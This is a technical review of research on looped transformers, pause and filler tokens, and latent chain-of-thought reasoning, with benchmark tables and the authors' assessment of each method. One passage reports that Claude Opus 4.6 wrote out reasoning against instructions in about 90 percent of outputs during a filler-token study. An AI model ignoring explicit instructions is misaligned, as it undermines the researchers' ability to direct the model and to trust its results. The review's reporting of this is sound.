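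Earlier designs that add the input directly to the state have a factor of exactly 1, while Huginn's design, which merges the two with a learned matrix, can learn any value. Among training runs of this second kind, the failed ones had learned factors of 1 or more, and the successful ones had stayed below 1. Parcae restricts A so that its factors always stay below 1. An unmodified looped model trained successfully at only one of the five learning rates the team tried. Adding Huginn's extra normalisation raised this to two, and Parcae succeeded at all five. The team also drew a separate loop count for each text in a batch, which reduced spikes in the loss.

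A looped model that trains stably may still do badly when run for more loops than it was trained with. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied why accuracy peaks and then collapses as loops are added, in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*. They trained 12 versions of a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers using four loops. The versions differed in the type and position of normalisation (the rescaling of vectors inside the network).

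The position of the normalisation mattered, but its type made hardly any difference. When normalisation left the main path of the state untouched, each pass added to the state without limit. Accuracy held for a few loops past four, then fell as the state drifted away from the states the layer was trained on. When normalisation also rescaled the main path, the state stayed bounded but settled on values that gave wrong answers. Adding separate opening and closing layers, as Huginn has, made little difference, as did penalising large changes between loops. Training with random loop counts helped most, although the states still drifted.

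Their remedy, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on instability. The penalty is based on an estimate of the factor by which one more pass would amplify a small change in the state. If the factor is below 1, small errors shrink with every pass and the state settles on a fixed point, a value that further passes leave unchanged. Calculating the factor exactly would take too much computation in a large model, so the team used an estimate that is noisy for any one example but correct on average. With STARS, the addition model stayed at 100 percent accuracy at every loop count they tested.

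They then fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 400,000 maths problems, with random loop counts between 1 and 16. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Same data, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

With STARS, going from four loops to eight lowered the score by 8.6 points, instead of 17.5, while doubling the work per token. The model still did best at four loops, even though its training had included loop counts up to 16. The fine-tuning was a single pass over the data with four processors, which may be too little to change behavior learned over trillions of tokens.

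In *Rectified Looped Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim at the same weakness by having each loop pass on a blend of its output and the state it started from, instead of its output alone. This spreads the changes more evenly over the run. They report better text prediction at the trained depth and less damage when the loop count at run time differs from the one in training, with no extra parameters.

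### What each loop is worth when the model trains with it

Prairie and colleagues found that, in models designed to loop from the start, the prediction loss falls along a saturating exponential curve as the loop count rises at run time. Each extra loop closes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap to a floor, so the absolute gains shrink quickly. In a model with 140 million parameters, the loss fell from 3.28 at one loop to 2.97 at four and 2.95 at eight. The score on Core, a bundle of benchmarks, rose from 7.5 to 13.5 and then 14.0. With the middle third of the layers in the loop, eight loops take about 1.7 times as many operations as four and raise the Core score by half a point.

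At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae beat an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, by 2.99 points on Core. It reached up to 87.5 percent of the quality of a transformer twice its size. The team also found that a developer with a fixed training budget should increase loops and training data together rather than only one of them.

That comparison holds the number of stored parameters fixed, so the looped model does more work per token than its rival. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held the work per token fixed instead. Every model in their main experiment runs 20 layers per token. Two layers at the start and two at the end run once, and the 16 in between come from a shared block:

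| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Stored parameters, relative to no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |

They trained 116 models at six computing budgets, with a separate set of runs for each loop count, and fitted one formula to all of the results. In the formula, a looped model predicts text as well as an ordinary model with this many parameters, when both train on the same number of tokens:

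effective size = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the shared block

In the fitted model, a block looped r times is worth r^φ times its stored size. If φ were 1, a block looped four times would be as good as four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The fit gave φ = 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53), so four loops make the shared block worth about 1.9 times its stored size and eight loops about 2.6 times.

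In their example, a four-loop model with 410 million parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. At equal training computation, looped models always had a higher loss than ordinary ones, and the gap widened with the loop count, from 0.03–0.06 at two loops to 0.09–0.12 at eight. A four-loop run with about 20 times the computation of the largest runs in the experiment had a gap of 0.061, in line with the smaller runs.

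Schwethelm and colleagues say that 0.46 describes their recipe and not looping in general. They tested two changes to it. The first, a common shortcut that Huginn and Parcae both use, sends the training signal back through only the later loops. This reduced the loss, because the saved computation allowed training on more tokens, but it lowered φ to 0.38, since the early loops no longer received a direct signal. The second, called hyperconnections, carries two parallel copies of the state between loops and mixes them. This raised φ to 0.65, and some two-loop models then matched or beat the ordinary ones. The ordinary models were not given hyperconnections, so the comparison probably favors the looped ones a little.

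They measured loss on general text, in which most tokens need little reasoning. On knowledge and reading-comprehension tasks, looped models trailed ordinary models by less than the loss suggested. On maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore much more informative about ordinary text prediction than about the tasks for which looping seems most promising.

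### LoopCoder-v2 and the case for a single extra loop

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result for high loop counts. They trained 7-billion-parameter coding models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, with one, two, three or four loops, and ran each model with the number of loops used in its training. Training them all took about a million GPU-hours. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The last column averages ten benchmarks.

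| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

The model with one extra loop did much better than the model with none, but the model with two extra loops did worse than the one with none. Each model ran at the number of loops it was trained with, so running past the trained depth can't explain the drop. The pattern didn't hold on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, where the four-loop model did best, with 41.4 against 35.3 for the single-loop model.

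The team's explanation depends on LoopCoder-v2's unusual parallel design. A normal looped model has to finish one loop for a token before it starts the next. In LoopCoder-v2, each later loop for a token takes the previous loop's state from the token before it, so the model can compute loops for neighbouring tokens at the same time, and several loops take about as long as one. However, every extra loop then works partly from the wrong token's state. The team measured this mismatch as the distance between the states of neighbouring tokens and found it nearly constant from loop to loop, while the second loop brought the largest benefit. On this account, the third loop introduces about as much mismatch as the second but brings less benefit.

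The account is plausible, but the measurements behind it are weaker than they look. The team reports that the mismatch exceeds the gain by 30 to 45 times at every extra loop, but this ratio has no clear meaning because the gain is a difference between probability distributions and the mismatch is a distance between vectors. The fourth loop also changed the model's predictions almost as much as the second did (1.58 against 1.75 on the team's scale), which the team interprets as preparation of the final output rather than useful refinement.

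Ouro, which finishes each loop before starting the next, improved with a third loop and slightly with a fourth. LoopCoder-v2's peak at two loops therefore looks like a result of its parallel design, which is faster but limits how many loops are useful.

When the team fine-tuned a version of the two-loop model to write out its reasoning, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 35.4 to 62.3. They report that, on these tasks, the same kind of written reasoning did not help the model without a loop. For a model of this design, more output tokens improved results far more than more loops did.

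### Reinforcement learning with loops

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use more loops. In ordinary pretraining, an extra loop helps only if it improves the prediction of the next token in existing text, and many of those predictions can barely be improved. In reinforcement learning, the model writes full solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely, so an extra loop would help whenever it led to more correct solutions.

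Looped models make this harder. The training step needs the probability the model gave each token when writing it, and that probability depends on how many loops the token received. *Closing the Loop* notes that the standard algorithms assume a fixed path of computation. Fast text-generation software makes the same assumption.

The Ouro team tried two workarounds. In the first, the model wrote with four loops, but training treated each token as if it had stopped when its running total crossed the threshold. The text and the training signal therefore came from different depths, and performance did not improve. In the second, writing and training both used four loops for every token. Training ran normally, but the resulting model did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from. The team suspects that models this small had little room left to improve after so much fine-tuning.

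Researchers have since addressed these obstacles separately. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) proposes spreading the credit for a correct answer over all the loops instead of only the last. *ScaleRLT* addresses the computation needed to write the solutions, which dominates this kind of training and grows with every loop. It makes the fast generation system and the training system compute exactly the same probabilities, even when they schedule the loops differently. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) instead trains a converted model at random loop counts, with averages of 4, 8 or 32, then uses signals from the model's own deeper runs to train it further.

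Such training would make extra loops useful at run time only if it moved the peak, so that a model like Ouro did better at eight loops than at four. If it only raises the score at four loops, operators get a better model but still gain nothing by running more loops.

### Whether the limit lies in looping or in training

The useful range of loop counts at run time follows the range used in training. Huginn, whose training averaged 32 loops, kept improving on some tasks up to 32 and had little left to gain at 64. Ouro, whose later training used four loops, peaked at three to five. Within the useful range, the first few loops bring most of the gain. Ouro gets clearly better when its count goes from two to four, but slower and worse at eight.

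The collapse beyond the trained range seems to result from present training methods. A single round of fine-tuning halved it in Ouro, and it disappeared completely in the toy addition model. Depth itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) reported in *Computational depth is all you need*, an article from the company Q Labs, that ordinary language models with separate weights in every layer kept improving up to 128 layers. Ouro-1.4B stops improving at around four or five loops, which amount to 96 and 120 layers. Very deep ordinary models were also unstable, and they did not train properly until the two researchers fed the state from an earlier block back in at regular intervals, much as Huginn feeds the original input into every loop.

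The Ouro team trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. More loops cannot supply facts that the weights do not hold, so scores on knowledge tests will level off as loops are added, however good the training.

Results differ on tasks that combine a few known rules. In another of the team's experiments, small models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in a single step, without writing anything down. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8 percent right. A three-layer block looped four times, which does the same amount of computation with a quarter of the layers, got 92.2 percent.

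A model whose state settles on a fixed point is safe to run for any number of loops, but loops after it has settled use computation without changing the answer. To benefit from 30 or 60 loops, a developer would need a model that takes that long to settle, and would probably have to train it on problems that need that many steps.

In the scaling experiments, φ is between 0.38 and 0.65, so doubling the loops doubles the computation in the shared block and makes the block perform roughly as if it had 1.3 to 1.6 times as many parameters. That range comes from models with at most eight loops, and its upper end depends on a design change that researchers have only started to test.

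## Pause and filler tokens: extra computation in positions that carry no text

Pause or filler tokens add computation by giving the network extra positions with no content, whereas a looped transformer runs more layers at each position. A pause token may be a special symbol used in training or an ordinary character such as a dot. A row of these tokens goes between the question and the answer, and the network runs all its layers at each one.

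### How an empty position can help

Take an 80-layer model that has read a 100-token question and must answer at once. It predicts the first token of the answer at the last position of the question, using the vectors it has computed at those 100 positions. Ten dots after the question change the computation as follows:

1. Each dot enters the bottom layer as the same vector, and only its place in the sequence distinguishes it from the others.
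2. In every layer, attention brings information from the question and from earlier dots into each dot's vector. Different dots can collect different things, such as two separate facts that the answer needs.
3. The feed-forward part of each layer transforms what each dot has collected.
4. The keys and values of the dots go into the KV cache, where the position that produces the answer can read them.

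The model now computes its answer from 110 positions. The ten extra positions take as much computation as ten written tokens, about 1.4 trillion operations in total for Llama 2 70B.

Adding filler dots doesn't lengthen the serial chain of computation. The KV cache passes information only upward through the layers, so in an 80-layer model the longest chain is 80 layers however many dots there are. This holds even if the model writes the dots itself. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as a written reasoning token can.

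Whether the extra width helps depends on the problem. *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid's algorithm needs a chain of divisions, each using the result of the last. A cruder method tests many candidate divisors separately and keeps the largest that works, and a model could spread those tests over many positions.

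### Training a model to use pauses

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, trained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters with a special pause token, which they could add at three stages:

- **Pretraining:** They inserted pauses at random places, filling 10 percent of each 2,048-token sequence. The loss skipped every prediction whose correct answer was a pause, so the model never had to learn to produce one.
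- **Fine-tuning:** For each task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the target answer.
- **Inference:** They added the same number of pauses after the question and ignored the model's output until the last one.

The table gives the larger model's scores on nine tasks, measured by accuracy, exact match or F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer). Where the model received pauses at inference, the score is the better of its results with 10 and 50 pauses.

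| Task | No pauses | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning and inference only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
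| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses at every stage, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks, but by more than about three points only on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Taking the better of two settings also slightly favours the pause models. The SQuAD gain, by far the largest, disappeared in the 130-million-parameter model, which improved on six tasks.

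Goyal and colleagues had expected pauses to help a small model most, because it has the least capacity. They now suspect that a small model has too few parameters to do anything different at the extra positions. For reading comprehension, they speculate that the extra positions let the network spread its attention more finely over the passage.

Without pauses in pretraining, the gains were smaller and two scores fell. Adding plain dots to a model that had never trained with pauses brought no gain. The team conjectures that ordinary pretraining biases a model toward quick answers. When a model had trained with pauses at every stage, its performance dropped sharply if the team removed them at inference. The GSM8K score peaked at 10 pauses and fell back to roughly the baseline at 50.

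For a 100-token prompt, adding ten pause tokens takes about as many operations as adding two layers to this 24-layer model. Goyal and colleagues argue that two extra layers could not produce a gain like the one on SQuAD, but they didn't train the larger model to check.

### Dots in place of written reasoning

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether dots could entirely replace a chain of thought. They trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every digit place. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

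The work of checking every triple grows with the cube of the list's length, so it soon exceeds what a few layers can do at the list's own positions. The model can divide this work among the dots. Each dot can add one pair of strings in one layer and check in the next whether the list contains a third string that completes the triple. The final position then checks whether any dot found a match.

On lists of 12 strings, models reached 100 percent accuracy with dots before the answer. Models that answered immediately reached 66 percent, which is close to guessing on this data, even though they trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six strings, models could learn the task with or without dots.

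To test whether the dots held useful computation, the team froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98 percent with 60 percent of the original dots.

In the second task, the model had to unscramble strings and count the pairs that add up to zero. The key to the scramble came at the end of the input, so the model could not start on the problem while reading. Here the filler was the scrambled input again, with dots between the strings. The best of five runs scored 93.6 percent with filler, 95.1 percent with written reasoning and 78.7 percent with neither.

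The models learned to use dots only under narrow conditions. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written reasoning that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, a method the models could carry out in parallel across the dots. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71 percent on lists of 14 strings, the same as with no dots. When each step of the written reasoning depended on the result of the last, as in most human reasoning, the training did not carry over to the dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary text contains mostly this serial reasoning, so Pfau and colleagues thought existing language models were unlikely to benefit from filler.

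### What pauses can add in theory

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, worked out which additional problems transformers can solve with pause tokens. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers and vectors whose size grows only logarithmically with input length. Which problems become solvable depends on the precision of the numbers inside the network.

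A constant-precision transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input. With a polynomial number of pauses (at most some fixed power of the input length), such transformers can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰, the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. Without pauses, they can compute only some of those functions.

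London and Kanade show that pauses are enough by building a transformer that imitates a given circuit. Each gate and each wire between gates gets its own pause token. The positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place, record which wire leads to which gate. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value at the wire's source. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward part turns the sum into a 0 or a 1.

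The proof that pauses are necessary uses the fact that a transformer without them has only one position per input token, so a circuit whose size is some fixed power of the input length can simulate it. Complexity theorists had already shown that for any fixed power, AC⁰ contains functions that need larger circuits. A transformer therefore needs pauses to compute those functions, and it can compute them if it has enough.

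This proof allows different weights for each input length. If one efficient procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade could prove a gap only for transformers of a given depth, with a number of pauses that grows faster than any polynomial.

With logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with pauses match a larger class, TC⁰. Its circuits also have threshold gates, which test whether enough of their inputs are 1. London and Kanade couldn't prove that pauses are necessary in this case, because that would require lower bounds on threshold circuits that nobody has found yet.

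Serial depth therefore remains the limit under the theorem. London and Kanade show that, at constant precision, for any number of layers there is a deeper transformer that solves problems the shallower one can't, even when both get polynomially many pause tokens. For logarithmic precision, Pfau and colleagues similarly conclude that a transformer with filler dots stays inside TC⁰, while a long enough written chain of thought can take it outside. Extra loops can supply the depth that pauses can't, and a looped model that also receives padding gets both this depth and the padding's extra parallel computation.

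London and Kanade also trained two-layer models to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without pauses, the models did no better than chance once strings reached 100 bits. With one pause per bit, they did much better, but only when training supplied the correct intermediate result at each pause. Models trained only on the final answer learned nothing, with or without pauses. This experiment and Pfau and colleagues' both suggest that models rarely learn to use pauses without that kind of supervision.

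### Filler tokens in deployed models

The first tests on deployed models mostly found no benefit. Sachan had models write filler, such as counting, before answering, which didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K, and a second prompt gave similar results, but it showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks. One reader of Sachan's post suggested that the strange text had moved GPT-4 away from behaviour learned in later training, without adding useful computation.

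Around the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported much stronger effects in newer models. He tested questions that chain two or three facts together, such as the birthplace of a book's author, and allowed no written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer greatly improved the most capable models' accuracy. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18 to 34 percent.

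Repeating the problem several times helped the models Greenblatt tested about as much as counting did. In the first copy, each position has access only to the words up to that point, but in the second copy every position has access to the whole question. The repeated words therefore start with better information than filler dots do.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) compared 13 models on two tasks, again without written reasoning. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, and the prompt included ten worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

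| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The model wrote out reasoning, against instructions, in about 90 percent of its outputs. The team discarded those outputs, which probably left the easier problems. For the models in the table, the team could prevent written reasoning by supplying the filler and the start of the answer.

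The filler's content also mattered, which extra computation alone wouldn't explain. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting but did gain from other sequences. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 90 percent to almost zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of following the short answer format.

Brauer and colleagues provide the best evidence that some models compute at filler positions. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On small systems of equations, it raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2.

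Inside the models, on questions that require adding two facts, the first fact appeared in the vectors of early dots, the second in those of later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, its vectors still contained both facts but not the sum.

They also replaced the KV cache entries at the filler positions with entries from a different question that had the same addend. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The cached results at the dots are therefore specific to the question and directly influence the answer.

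Some gains from filler don't come from extra computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from reading any earlier text. On multiplication without worked examples, accuracy was 60.7 percent with the block, 60.9 percent with ordinary filler and 57.3 percent with no filler. The blocked positions couldn't have computed anything about the question, so something else must account for the gain, perhaps the shift in positions or in how attention is spread. Sachan's reader had raised a similar objection about GPT-4.

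The gains also shrink on a wider range of tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written reasoning. Filler tokens had practically no effect on average across its benchmarks. Repeating the question gave a moderate improvement for GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. Filler helped GPT-5.4 on the Sally-Anne test, which asks what a person with a false belief will do, but made the Opus models worse at it.

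The studies that found large gains used short problems that depend on a few lookups or sums, which are probably less common in the broader benchmarks. Baherwani and colleagues say that even on these problems, filler helps much less than written reasoning. They also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither produced a filler advantage that lasted at test time. This result fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that pauses help little when they are introduced only after pretraining.

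### How pause tokens count toward a limit

The network does the same computation at a pause token whether the token is in the prompt or generated by the model, but the token can be billed as input or output depending on where it appears.

| Source of the pause token | Counted as | Limited by an output-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | Output | Yes |
| A user or developer puts it in the prompt | Input | No |
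| The provider's system inserts it | Whatever the provider decides, possibly nothing | Only if the provider counts it as output |

Pauses help about as much when they are supplied in the prompt as when the model writes them. On multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.0 percent when it wrote the pauses itself and 80.7 percent when Baherwani and colleagues supplied them, a difference within the margin of error. A user close to an output cap could therefore move the pauses into the prompt and keep most of the gain. The pauses have to go after the question, since placing them before it raised the score by only 1.6 points.

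Providers also have a reason to prefer pause tokens in the prompt, since the model processes them all in a single pass during prefill but needs a separate pass for each one it generates. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to train models that shift computation from decoding into prefill, because this could make responses cheaper to serve.

The third case is the hardest for an outsider to check. Anthropic's *Token counting* page states that its counts may include tokens the company adds automatically for "system optimizations" and doesn't bill for. The page doesn't identify those tokens or suggest they are pauses, but it does show that a provider can add tokens to a request without charging for them.

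If a provider inserted ten uncounted pause tokens before every output token of Llama 2 70B, a 500-token answer would take about 770 trillion operations instead of 70 trillion, ignoring attention over the longer context. The serial chain would still be at most 40,000 layers, because only the 500 written tokens carry results back to the bottom of the network. Looping the whole stack 11 times for each token would take about the same number of operations, but the chain could reach 440,000 layers.

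## Latent chain of thought: reasoning in vectors instead of words

Pause tokens leave the serial chain short because a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed. A latent chain of thought replaces the dot with the model's own internal vector. At each step, the network feeds the vector from its top layer into its bottom layer at the next position, without choosing a word in between.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general form for these models:

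- hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)
- eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

F is the whole transformer, hₜ is the vector it produces at the latest position, and eₜ₊₁ is the next input. The function g either passes the vector on unchanged or applies a small learned transformation. After K such steps, the model goes back to writing tokens, and its answer depends on the question and the K vectors.

### How Coconut computes a latent step

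Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They built it on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. To answer a question, it goes through these steps:

1. The system adds a marker after the question to open the latent phase, and the network reads the question and the marker in one pass.
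2. The top layer's vector at the marker becomes the first continuous thought. It skips the step that would turn it into a word and enters the bottom layer as the next input.
3. The network runs a full forward pass on that vector, which produces the second thought. This repeats for a set number of thoughts.
4. A second marker closes the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

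The team also tried a small classifier that decided when to end the latent reasoning. It worked about as well as a fixed number of latent thoughts, so they used the fixed number.

Each latent thought takes one full forward pass, so n thoughts take about as many operations as n written tokens and add the same serial depth. For Llama 2 70B, 500 latent thoughts would take about 70 trillion operations and form a chain of up to 40,000 layers, the same as 500 written tokens, but the model would output no text.

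A latent chain also carries more information from step to step than a written one. Each token GPT-2 writes carries fewer than 16 bits back to the bottom layer, while each continuous thought in the smallest GPT-2 carries 768 numbers. A looped model also feeds vectors back, but it revises the vector at the same position. Coconut moves to a new position at each step and keeps its earlier thoughts in the KV cache, where later positions can read them.

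### Replacing written steps one at a time

Nobody has a collection of correct vectors for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and removed the text in stages. With two thoughts per written step, the training sequence for a three-step problem changes like this:

| Stage | What the model sees between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3 |
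| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

The loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so training rewards a thought only for helping the model predict what comes next, not for reproducing the words it replaced.

Training with n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes, one after another, because each thought is the input to the next. Training on a written chain takes one pass, since the correct tokens are known in advance and the network can process them all in parallel.

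### What Coconut gained and where it lost

Hao and colleagues ran tests on the GSM8K maths problems and two logic tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In both logic tasks, the model gets a list of invented facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and must work out what follows from them. ProsQA is harder because its facts form a branching graph with many dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the team's average token counts in brackets.

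| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Direct answer | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Staged training, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

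With six latent thoughts, Coconut doubled the score of direct answering on GSM8K but stayed almost nine points behind written reasoning. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by nearly 20 points, because the model that wrote out its steps often invented links or followed a path to the wrong conclusion.

Most of the gain on ProsQA came from the training schedule, however, so it is weak evidence that the vectors help. A model that went through the same staged training but had no thoughts scored 95.5, and the version with pause tokens scored 96.6. Hao and colleagues conclude that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks. Of the three tasks, the vectors clearly helped only on GSM8K, by 10 points over pause tokens and 12.5 over no thoughts.

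The team explains the ProsQA result as a search that keeps several options open. They made the model switch to words after one or two thoughts and measured the probability it gave to each possible next concept. In one example, the leading concept after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch, so it had not committed to the first one. This is suggestive, but an ordinary model also spreads its probability over several next words. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) builds a theory on a similar idea, that latent reasoning suits exploration because a vector can hold several paths at once, while written reasoning suits precise calculation. The theory still has to explain why the model without thoughts explored almost as well.

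### Falling behind as models grow

Later methods tried to guide the vectors better. CODI trains a model to match the internal state of a second model that has read the written solution. SIM-CoT trains an extra decoder alongside the model to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that most studies of such methods use small models, and the results below suggest why that matters. They come from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, which proposes a design called LOTUS and compares models on GSM8K after training them all on the same data.

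| Base model | Written chain of thought | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

CODI nearly matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but trailed it by 5.7 points at 1 billion parameters and by 10.7 at 3 billion. All the latent methods improved with size, but written reasoning improved faster. The gap for KaVa, which refines a group of thoughts in parallel, also widened from 1.9 points to 5.8.

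Short solutions make up the training data in these comparisons. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, tested what happens as the written solutions get longer and more natural. They compared two ways of training:

- **Indirect supervision**, as in CODI and Coconut, generates the thoughts one after another during training and judges them by what follows from them.
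- **Direct supervision** takes the thoughts from the written solution itself. In the team's own version, C-MTP, each thought is the average of the input vectors of two to four neighbouring tokens, and the model learns to predict those tokens. The network can process the whole chain in one pass, so a training step takes about half as long as CODI's.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 1B, with CODI at its best number of thoughts and C-MTP at two tokens per thought.

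| Training and test problems | Tokens in the written chain | Written chain of thought | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, solutions as bare expressions | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K, solutions in sentences | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| MATH, solutions the model wrote itself | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

Latent reasoning fell even further behind written reasoning on MATH, a set of much harder problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 52.8 percent with a written chain averaging 547 tokens, 14.5 percent with CODI and 14.2 percent with C-MTP. Yerram and colleagues conclude that the simplified benchmarks overstate how useful these methods are.

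The collapse on MATH is convincing as a test of current methods, but it doesn't separate the difficulty of reasoning in vectors from the difficulty of reasoning in far fewer steps. CODI replaced 547 tokens with 10 latent thoughts, so its chain was about 55 times shorter and involved much less computation. Doubling the number of thoughts to 20 lowered the score to 13.0, so the shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation, but the study included no model trained with hundreds of thoughts fed back from the top layer. C-MTP used 272 steps on average, but it builds each thought from tokens the model has sampled, so its failure is weak evidence about feeding internal states back directly.

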